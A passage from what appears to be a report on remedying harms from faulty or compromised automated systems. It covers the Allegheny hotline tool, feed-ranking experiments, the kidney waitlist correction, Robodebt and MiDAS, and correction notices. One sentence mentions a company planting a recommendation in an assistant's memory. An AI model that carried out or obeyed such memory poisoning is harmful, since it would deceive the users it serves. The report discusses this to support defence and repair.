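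Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Later visits supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

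Among the cases that should have been mandatory, staff screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the tool caused the rise from 58% to 71%, the cases that lost their mandatory label through the fault should have shown a smaller rise, which is hard to reconcile with this result. However, some groups may have had too few cases to show a difference.

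Later work on the same tool gives reason not to rely on the exact percentages. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated their earlier study after the county sent them better data and told them that some identification numbers were unreliable. They again reached their main finding, that staff using the tool made less racially unequal decisions than the tool would have made alone. But an apparent rise of about ten percentage points in the screen-in rate disappeared. The tool had also seemed 4.5 points more accurate than the staff who used it, and now seemed two points less accurate. They did not recheck the comparison of right and wrong scores.

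### Why staff caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't test which features of the hotline mattered, but they suggested several after talking to county staff. Workers heard the call themselves and had both the access and the time to check the family's history in the county's records, which still held the correct information when the tool read a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

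The tool gave no explanation for its scores. A list of its inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

Most of these safeguards disappear when a filter removes an item altogether. Hotline workers handled every call, whatever its score, but the tip-line investigators never saw the withheld reports, so they could not use them to check the filter's output. Reviewer 12 closed the file on the company for lack of a second witness, which was a reasonable decision on the evidence available. Investigators read the 112 replacements and dismissed most of them, so people's judgement can limit the damage from amplified items, but not from hidden ones.

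The agency can't show investigators every report, as the hotline does, because they would have to read 10,000 a month instead of 500. But it could let them search the rejected reports. Reviewer 12 might then have searched for the company's name before closing the file and found the second witness.

### Over-reliance on automated advice

The hotline result is more encouraging than much of the earlier research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. This bias leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag (errors of omission) and to act on its bad advice (errors of commission). De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies of airline pilots who relied on automated warnings instead of checking for themselves, and note that bad advice to doctors can lead to unnecessary and invasive tests.

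Complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it. People's experience and confidence also affect it. Investigators who rush through 500 reports a month would probably resist bad scores less than staff in Allegheny County did.

People can also trust a system too little. In some experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement even when they knew the algorithm was more accurate. Giving them some control over its output made them more willing to use it. Staff who learn that a compromised filter misled them for eight months may likewise ignore it once it works again.

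People may rely on some scores and recommendations more than others. When human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations in Maryland, judges were more likely to follow those that were too lenient on violent offenders, and tended to discount those that were too harsh. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An investigator should therefore estimate how often people followed wrong scores separately for scores that were too high and too low, and for different groups of people.

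All of this research dates from 2020 or earlier, so it doesn't cover current AI assistants, which can write fluent justifications for bad advice. One of the studies did find, though, that explanations can mislead users.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers have measured the effect of social media ranking by changing it for randomly chosen users. These experiments tested ordinary feeds and deliberate redesigns, not compromised feeds. Several measure affective polarization, or hostility between supporters of opposing parties, by asking people to rate a party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

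*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and marked posts with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension moved the marked posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

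After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 points warmer than their control group did (95% range 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated them 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Anger and sadness also changed in surveys placed within the feed, with anger falling by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer hostile posts. The effects on emotion were not significant in a survey the day after the experiment ended, so they probably faded quickly. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

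In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In summer 2023 they paid US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study. In this group, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not change significantly.

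Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it, possibly because they kept following the accounts they had already chosen. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and people new to it began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

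Gauthier and colleagues conclude that first exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not survey the newly exposed group again after returning it to a chronological feed. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to an algorithm than people who don't. The contrast between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality.

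*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and longest of these trials. For six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people were assigned to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings that changed their desktop Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. One ranking, for example, promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added reliable news. Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other side by about 1.5 points. They had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so the trial shows that a small effect can persist under continued exposure, but not whether it lasts after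 people return to the old feed.

### How long the effects last

Studies of single messages also show effects fading. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined results from 77 attempts to reduce partisan hostility, in 25 published studies. On average, they moved people by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. The researchers then gave 3,500 people several treatments at once and over 5,000 people repeated treatments (sample sizes from Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, 2025). Neither approach produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting effect.

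Repetition did help for a while in *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a study of 2,588 people who read messages about climate change. A week later, 32% of the effect remained for people who had read one message and 83% for those who had read three. By eight weeks this difference had disappeared, and only 6% to 8% of people remained persuaded. Three messages also persuaded people no more strongly than one, so the formula, which assumes that every exposure adds the same amount, would have overstated their effect.

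Other effects have faded less. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) showed some people a clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel, that argued for breaking up large technology companies. These viewers wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more companies than people who had watched a cooking video when asked straight afterwards, and 0.23 more about a week later, so nearly half the effect remained. The researchers also tried to measure whether a second exposure adds to the first, but their estimates were too imprecise to tell. They calculated that even if the second had as much effect as the first, a simple experiment would need about 12,000 people to detect it, and their full design about 36,000.

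These studies suggest that an investigator should treat changes in people's opinions separately from changes in their feeds. An opinion formed from a few posts may fade within weeks. But if a compromised feed led someone to follow 20 new accounts, those accounts will keep supplying posts after the repair, even if a later correction or notice changes the person's mind about a post. The operator can measure this from its own records by counting the follows that came from amplified posts and checking how many remain.

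### Multiplying a small effect by months and millions

Multiplying the effect found in a short experiment by the length of a compromise assumes that influence grows in proportion to time, and a comparison of two studies doesn't support that assumption. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about 2 points in a week, which would become 55 points over six months if it grew at a constant rate. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 points in their six-month trial. The comparison is rough because the rankings, platforms and measures differed.

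The effect per post isn't constant either. Participants in the ten-day experiment viewed an average of 158 posts a day, including about 17 that the researchers classed as hostile. Reducing hostile posts by 91% removed about 15 a day, while increasing them by 23% added about 4. Both changes moved people's ratings by similar amounts, so the effect was roughly 0.02 points per removed post and 0.09 per added post. Part of this gap may be chance, given the wide ranges. The added posts also differed from the removed ones because they matched the reader's own politics and came from other participants' feeds. An investigator who used the wrong figure could still misestimate the effect by a factor of four or five.

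Multiplying an uncertain effect by a large population can make it look alarming without making it any more certain. Suppose an experiment estimates that a distorted feed changed the votes of 0.1% of users, with a 95% range of −0.1% to 0.3%. For 50 million users, the estimate is 50,000 votes, but the range runs from 50,000 votes in the opposite direction to 150,000, so it still includes no effect.

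The people in an experiment may also differ from a platform's other users. Gauthier and colleagues found their political effects in 1,206 people who had previously avoided the algorithm, and the effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Applying those effects to all X users would extend them to the much larger group in which switching feeds changed nothing. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political.

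Experiments can also underestimate the effects of a compromise. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand people, everyone else keeps posting as before. A fault that affects a whole platform changes which posts get attention, and politicians, journalists and other users may then write more of whatever succeeds. Stray and colleagues say their trial can't measure these wider effects, and they expect their rankings would have a stronger effect if a whole platform used them. A harmful change could also have a stronger effect across a whole platform than in a trial.

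An operator may be able to measure the fault's effect on its own users instead of relying on other people's experiments. If a faulty version reached half of its servers two weeks before the rest, and users were assigned to servers more or less at random, the operator can compare what the two groups clicked, shared and followed during those weeks. Researchers did something similar in Allegheny County, where false zeros allowed them to compare families with right and wrong scores. The operator's comparison reveals little about beliefs unless someone was surveying users at the time, and no unaffected group remains once the fault has reached every server.

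## Remedies for people and decisions already affected

The replay gave the tip-line agency a list of 112 hidden reports. The senders have already waited months, but investigators can still act on many of the reports. The agency also has to decide what to do about the 112 reports that took their places, and what to tell the people involved.

### What can still be changed

The right remedy depends mainly on whether the decision is still open and whether the thing a person lost still exists.

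| Remedy | When it can work | Example | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening the case | Someone can still make the decision properly | Reviewer 12 reopens the file on the company and calls the second witness | Evidence that has disappeared since |
| Restoring a lost place | The queue or ranking still exists | A wrongly rejected applicant gets first refusal on the next vacancy | Time already spent waiting |
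| Compensation | The opportunity has gone, but money covers part of the loss | A supplier receives payment for a contract it should have had a chance to win | Losses without a price, such as an illness |
| Reversing a whole class of decisions | One faulty method produced all of them | A government cancels every debt the method created | The few decisions that were right, which it also cancels |
| Telling people what they saw or missed | They can still act or change their minds | A feed's users learn that it hid posts about a local election | Choices they made before the notice |

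Many people need more than one. An applicant who gets the next vacancy has still lost the wages from the first.

Compensation is difficult when an investigator knows how many people lost out but not which ones. In the earlier example of a finance job, a hiring tool recommended 30 of 100 Black applicants, when an equal rate would have meant 50. So it should have recommended 20 of the 70 people it rejected, but nobody can identify them. If each missed recommendation cost $1,000 in expected wages, the employer owes $20,000. Splitting that equally among the 70 gives each person about $286. The total is right, but 50 people are paid for a loss they didn't suffer and 20 get far too little. US courts have sometimes divided back pay this way in discrimination cases.

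### Deciding which reports come first

If the legal deadline has passed for the claims in a fifth of the 112 reports, about 22 reports are too late and 90 are still in time. The agency should start with the 90 but keep the other 22. One of the late reports may describe a bribe by the same manager as a report that is still in time, and so supply a missing witness. Some courts also extend a deadline if nobody could have discovered the wrongdoing sooner.

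It is tempting to read the reports about the most serious harm first. But a large fraud that ended last year may lose nothing by waiting another month, while a smaller hazard does more damage every day. The agency should therefore rank reports by the cost of delay:

priority = (benefit of acting today − benefit of acting in a month) × chance the report is sound ÷ hours of work

Here are four invented reports, with benefits on a scale from 0 to 100 and the usual 40% chance that investigators would confirm each one:

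| Report | Benefit today | Benefit in a month | Hours | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished fraud, claim expires in ten days | 60 | 0 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Unsafe product still on sale | 80 | 50 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Very large finished fraud, three years left to sue | 100 | 99 | 12 | 0.03 |
| Old bribe, deadline passed | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The very large fraud comes third even though it matters most. A report with a priority of zero still needs a date by which someone will read it, or new urgent cases could keep it at the bottom forever.

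The second column reflects how reversible the harm is. A fraud victim can get money back with interest, so delay harms that person less than it harms someone whom the unsafe product could injure. The scores are rough guesses, and two reviewers would disagree about some of them, but they only need to separate the urgent reports from the rest.

The agency must first identify the urgent reports. If someone spends ten minutes on each of the 90 reports, noting any deadline and whether the harm is continuing, this takes 15 hours. The agency should also group reports about the same event, since ten reports of one bribe need only one investigation.

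### Backdated places on the US kidney waiting list

A correction to the US kidney transplant waiting list shows how lost places can be restored on a large scale, and what that involves. Patients had lost their places because of a clinical formula whose developers had deliberately included race. The formula was not AI, and nobody had tampered with it.

The formula estimates how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, mainly from the level of a waste product called creatinine. A lower estimate, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. Two widely used versions multiplied the figure for Black patients by 1.21 and 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. Adults on the waiting list start accruing waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney first. A Black patient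 whose eGFR would otherwise have been 18 got 21.8 from one version and 20.9 from the other, and so did not start accruing waiting time.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, banned race-based formulas from 27 July 2022. That helped future patients but left existing ones with the late start dates they already had. A second policy, in force from 5 January 2023, gave every kidney transplant programme a year to correct them:

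1. Tell every candidate on the list about the review.
2. Search Black candidates' old laboratory results for a date when the race-based eGFR was above 20 and a race-neutral one was 20 or below.
3. Send the proof to the OPTN, which backdates the candidate's waiting time to that date.
4. Tell every candidate whether they qualified.
5. Sign a statement that the review is complete.

The second step is a simple replay that often needs only one laboratory report, because many laboratories printed both figures side by side.

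The OPTN board paper *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022) records the arguments behind this design. The committees first proposed a voluntary review because they expected large hospitals to object to the work. Public commenters overwhelmingly favoured making the review compulsory, because otherwise a patient's correction would depend on which hospital had listed them.

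Some committee members wanted to exclude patients who had qualified through dialysis. They argued that doctors refer patients of every race too late, so the formula might not have caused the delay. The committees kept these patients in but tightened the test for everyone, requiring that the race adjustment had kept the patient above the threshold. A patient whose eGFR fell from 22 to 19 when recalculated without the adjustment would qualify. A patient whose eGFR fell from 14 to 11 would not, because 14 was already low enough.

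The committees also considered giving everyone the same credit, but rejected it because people had lost such different amounts of time. The first year's results support that decision. The corrections added a median of 1.7 years, but a quarter added 0.9 years or less and the largest added 21, according to *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). A standard credit of 1.7 years would have moved some people ahead of patients who had really waited longer, and left the person whose correction was 21 years more than 19 years short.

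By the January 2024 deadline, the OPTN had processed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients, and all 230 active programmes had signed the statement. Only 41% of the corrections had gone through by the end of June 2023. The delay mattered because patients were dying or leaving the list while they waited for a review, and the policy set one deadline for everyone instead of putting the most urgent cases first.

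### What the correction did for Black patients and for others

In March 2026 Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national study of the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covered 181,314 adults on the active waiting list, 56,344 of them Black, and transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. By the end of that period, 21,119 candidates had received corrections. HealthDay (2026) reported that the median gain was again 1.7 years of waiting time and the total was 51,061 years.

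The researchers used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the months before a policy, then measures how far the rate jumps when the policy starts and whether its slope changes. HCPLive gives the results:

| Group | Jump in transplants per 1,000 listings (95% range) | Later change per month (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidates | +5.3 (3.5 to 7.0) | −0.10 (−0.17 to −0.03) |
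| All other candidates | No significant change (−1.8 to 0.7) | −0.10 (−0.15 to −0.05) |

Both groups' rates then declined at the same pace, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit to Black candidates was wearing off. (News reports give the jump for other candidates as +0.6, but the middle of the range is about −0.6, so they have probably lost a minus sign.)

Of the candidates with corrections, 7,484 received a kidney during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Many would have received one anyway, perhaps later, so this number doesn't measure the policy's effect.

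An earlier registry analysis supports the same conclusion. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared 166,099 candidates over the 14 months on either side of the change. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the list fell, with no apparent difference between the groups. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, also found that deaths fell for every group after the 2022 ban, so the decline can't be clearly attributed to either policy.

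Ebony Boulware, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the 2026 study, concluded that the findings suggest no harm to people of other races. A rough calculation partly supports this. If every extra kidney for a Black candidate had meant one fewer for someone else, the rate for other candidates would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000 listings, a drop outside the reported range. But the total number of transplants was growing, which could have hidden a smaller loss. Backdating changes the order of a queue without adding kidneys, so the correction must have made some people wait longer. The added wait for each of them was probably small because it was spread over so many people.

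### Who the kidney correction missed

About 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*. Some of the others had never lost any time. To find out what happened to the rest, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed all 274 patients whom the transplant system had identified as eligible at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago:

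| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
| Lacked the required laboratory records | 104 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years, an average of 2.7 each, and 27 had received a kidney by July 2024. Some of the 104 may never have had a qualifying result, but many had probably had blood tests in emergency departments, dialysis centres or independent laboratories whose records the hospital couldn't access. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports of clinics deleting old race-based results. This destroyed the evidence that patients needed, though the clinics may have seen it as part of the repair.

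Other patients had no old result to find. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some people learn they have kidney disease only when their kidneys fail. Jesse Schold, the researcher behind the 32% figure, suggested that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to old test results. The Chicago study found no significant difference in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation between those who gained time and those who didn't, though it covered only one hospital.

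How thoroughly a hospital searched for old results may also have affected the share of its patients who received corrections. Obayemi and colleagues cite shares of 26% and 54% at two other hospitals. Some hospitals asked patients and their doctors to look for old results, while others checked only their own files. The OPTN can't easily tell a thorough search from a poor one, because it asked programmes only for a signed statement. Its working group had preferred to collect a list of every Black candidate whom a programme found eligible or ineligible, but that would have required another public consultation and delayed the policy.

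Patients with missing records ended up worse off relative to others than before, because when 109 people at a hospital move up a queue, anyone who lost as much time but can't prove it falls behind them. The OPTN could have given these patients a small standard credit, such as 0.9 years, since three quarters of the corrections were at least that large. This would have credited some people with time they hadn't lost, but requiring full proof also causes errors, all of which harm people with poor records.

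The policy also did nothing for patients who died before anyone referred them for a transplant, because it covered only people on the list. Backdating also could not help the 26 in Chicago who had already received a kidney, even if they had spent extra years on dialysis first. Compensation is the main remedy left for such people. Robinson (2024), in *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*, counted at least ten lawsuits against the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that administers the system. In February 2026 a judge was considering whether one of them could go ahead as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

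According to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, transplant programmes can submit waiting time corrections at any time, so a patient who finds an old test result next year can still use it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used an automated formula rather than AI, led to a different kind of remedy because the method itself was unlawful. From 2015, the government averaged each person's annual income from tax records over 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the average was higher than the income they had reported while on benefits.

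Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half. The formula averaged their annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they were unemployed, and so produced a debt they didn't owe.

The government would have needed years-old payslips for hundreds of thousands of people to calculate the right figures. But in November 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful, so it could cancel the debts without checking whether each person had been overpaid. According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment, the unlawful debts totalled about A$1.76 billion and were raised against about 433,000 people.

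The government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It made most of the refunds in late 2020, about a year after conceding the point, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. The interest took until September 2022, partly because it depended on the category of each person's debt.

Refunds and interest did not compensate people for the distress the scheme had caused. A royal commission reported in 2023 on how officials had designed and defended the scheme, and according to SBS, the first settlement had not taken into account what the commission uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025. Rowland, the attorney-general, wrote in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that it would be the largest class action settlement in Australian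 history if the court approved it.

The Federal Court of Australia's notice of that settlement (2025) sets out a total of A$548.5 million, made up of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

People had to register for this money, whereas the refunds had not depended on individual claims. About 125,000 people registered, SBS reported. The two settlements don't cover exactly the same group, but most of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts apparently did not register. The average payment is A$3,800 per registrant before any deduction for the company that funded the lawsuit, and the administration budget is up to A$480 per registrant. In August 2026 the funder went to an appeals court over its own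 share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

Compensation payments should begin before the end of 2026. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements and income testing* explains that the government is changing the law so that the payments don't count as income. Without that change, people still on benefits could lose some of their support because they were compensated.

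### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made similar errors with another rule-based system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, often with no human involvement. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period that included weeks when people had not worked. It sent many questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking, then treated the lack of a reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits.

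Many of the people accused of fraud had missed the deadline to appeal, so a remedy that relied on appeals would have excluded those with the worst notices. Michigan reopened the cases itself. It reviewed 22,427 fully automated findings and found no fraud in 93% of them. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after the Michigan Supreme Court allowed people to seek damages, the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

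With an error rate that high, Michigan could have reversed every finding at little cost. If an average case involved $2,000 (an invented figure), reversing them all would have wrongly given up 7% of that, or $140 a case. In general, reversing everything costs less than individual review when

share of decisions that were right × amount at stake < cost of reviewing one case

An agency can estimate the share from a random sample of a few hundred cases before it chooses. The formula includes only monetary costs, so it leaves out the time innocent people spend waiting for individual review.

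### Individual correction or reversal of a whole class

That formula doesn't fit kidneys because a mistaken credit takes a place from another patient. When a government cancels a valid debt by mistake, each taxpayer bears only a small share of the cost. Accuracy therefore matters more when the thing being restored is scarce. The tip line has only 500 places a month, so forwarding all 1,592 withheld reports about the company would fill it for more than three months. The agency would do better to use the replay to select 112 and give them extra staff time.

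Reversal is faster, which matters most for people who are still paying or have a fraud finding on their record. An operator can also combine reversal with individual review by suspending every penalty on the first day, refunding the clear cases, and reviewing individually only where someone claims further losses. The Robodebt remedy eventually followed roughly this sequence, but it took six years and two lawsuits.

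Deciding when to make an outcome final is harder. People need to know when a decision will stop changing, and an agency can't keep reviewers on one failure forever. But the first Robodebt settlement came before the royal commission had examined the records, and the case had to be reopened. So an early payment should not require people to give up claims based on evidence not yet disclosed. The kidney policy handles this well, because the hospitals' deadline ended the organised search but not patients' right to a correction.

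After a look-back, an institution may also have to correct what it told others. U.S. Bank, for example, had to change its own alerts and file its late reports with the Treasury.

### People who gained from the error

Another report took the place of each tip-line report the filter hid, and the people who sent those replacements did nothing wrong. Investigators opened about 11 extra cases because of the replacements. Closing those cases would let real misconduct continue without helping anyone whose report was hidden. The agency should keep them open and find extra hours for the 112 hidden reports.

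Remedies are harder when two people want the same thing. Suppose a biased tool rejected one applicant, and the employer hired another who has since moved house for the job. The rejected applicant has a claim to the job, but dismissing the new employee would harm a second innocent person. In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation* (1976), a case about deliberate discrimination by people, the US Supreme Court allowed Black applicants whom a trucking company had turned away to receive seniority dating from their applications. Drivers hired in the meantime lost some relative seniority but kept their jobs.

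The kidney correction followed much the same principle. Other patients kept all the waiting time they had built up, although some people moved ahead of them. They had a fair claim to that time, but a much weaker one to a position they held only because the formula had started counting someone else's waiting time too late.

The protection owed to someone who gained from the compromised filter also depends on what they knew and how much they rely on the gain. A company that planted a recommendation in an assistant's memory has no good claim to keep it there. If a fault happened to amplify an author's posts, the author can reasonably keep the followers who chose to stay, but not a ranking score that the fault is still inflating.

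### Notices to people who saw distorted information

Platforms have told users that they had been exposed to distorted information, though the best-known example did not involve a compromised curator. In January 2018 Twitter emailed users in the United States about accounts run by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff had posed as Americans during the 2016 election. It eventually notified about 1.4 million people who had followed the accounts or interacted with them, for example by liking or sharing a post.

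People who had only seen the posts got no notice, even though a post can influence someone who reads it without clicking. Facebook's checking tool likewise told users only whether they had liked or followed one of the agency's accounts, although Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people may have seen the agency's posts on its site. An operator with exposure logs can notify everyone who saw an amplified item and no one else. Notifying people who didn't see it might make them doubt things they had good reason to believe.

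Twitter's email also didn't list the posts each person had interacted with. Someone who learns only that they "may have seen" propaganda can't tell which of their beliefs to reconsider. A more useful notice would include the posts, when they appeared, what was wrong with them, and links to accurate information.

### How far corrections undo earlier beliefs

Even a detailed notice may not fully restore what people believed before. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994) describes an experiment in which people read about a warehouse fire. An early message blamed paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Giving readers another cause, such as evidence of arson, reduced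 the effect.

Misinformation usually has only a small influence after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was slight on average. Porter and Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain in *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021) and found that they made beliefs more accurate by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

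A false claim can keep affecting people's attitudes after they stop believing it. Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) found that people who accepted a correction of a damaging claim about a politician still rated the politician lower than people who had never seen the claim. If a compromised feed amplified false accusations against a candidate, the operator's correction notice could therefore convince readers that the accusations were false and still leave them with a lower opinion of the candidate.

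These studies mostly tested corrections of a single claim, made within minutes or days. A notice after a long compromise may arrive months after hundreds of exposures, and nobody has good evidence of how well that works. Many people also won't read it. Suppose exposure raised belief in a false claim from 20% to 50%, and the correction removes four fifths of that rise for anyone who reads it. If 40% of users open the notice, average belief falls only to about 40%. Getting more people to open it would help more than improving the wording, so an operator should probably put the notice in the feed as well as in an email.

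### Telling people what they never saw

A correction addresses something a person has already read. When a filter hides an item, there is no false statement to correct, and the person may not know that anything is missing. But they may still have drawn a conclusion from its absence, as Reviewer 12 did when closing the file for lack of a second witness.

Suppose an investigator starts out 50% sure that a company is paying bribes. If it is, there is a 90% chance that a second witness's report will reach the investigator within a month. If it isn't, there is a 10% chance that a mistaken or malicious report will. If no report arrives in that month, the investigator's confidence should fall to 10%. If the investigator then learns that the filter was blocking all such reports, their absence is no longer evidence, and confidence should return to 50%. Reading a hidden report from a second witness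 would raise it to 90%.

A notice that "some reports were withheld" makes only the first of these two changes. The agency also has to deliver each withheld report and attach it to the file with its original arrival date.

Delivering hidden material is harder for a social feed than for one investigator who needs one file. The feed may have hidden thousands of posts from each user, and most people would have scrolled past nearly all of them. Sending everything would make the few that matter hard to find. If the operator chooses which posts to send, its choices could also distort what people see, so it should publish its selection rule and let users search the full list. Posts that could still change a decision, such as product recalls or scam warnings, should come first.

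Some hidden information is revealed too late to affect the decisions it was relevant to. A voter who learns in March about a post from the previous October can reconsider their opinion of a candidate but can't change their vote. The operator should still tell them, because they may want to complain, switch services or check other sources before the next election.

Rejected people need an explanation too. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants received false scores on a test of judgement. Many still rated their own ability according to those scores after the researchers told them the scores were invented. Someone rejected ten times by a faulty hiring tool may likewise have concluded that they are unsuited to the work, and a vague apology may not change that. If the operator has a corrected score, the explanation should include it.

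### Restoring an author's reach

People whose posts were hidden lost an audience that the operator can't restore. Suppose a local journalist lost 10,000 views over six months because of a fault. The operator could show the old posts now, but few people want last spring's council news. It could instead promote the journalist's new posts until they had gained 10,000 extra views. Those views would come from other writers, so spreading the promotion over several months would keep each writer's loss small.

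Promotion also changes what readers see for reasons unrelated to their interests. A safer first step is to remove any low score the fault left behind, then check that the journalist's posts reach as many people as similar authors' posts. If the journalist also missed out on followers, their posts may still reach fewer people after the score is corrected. In that case, temporary promotion to people who follow similar accounts is easier to justify. Lost advertising income is simpler to restore because the platform can estimate it from the missing views and pay it.

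These remedies can't start until the author knows the post was demoted. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give an author reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaking the site's rules. When a fault demotes a post, nobody has made that decision, so the author may never receive a notice. The operator should send one anyway, with the dates and the estimated number of lost views, and let the author choose between having new posts promoted and having the old ones shown again. For the tip line, a message to a sender's work email address could reveal a whistleblower to the employer they reported, so the agency should reply only through the channel the sender chose.
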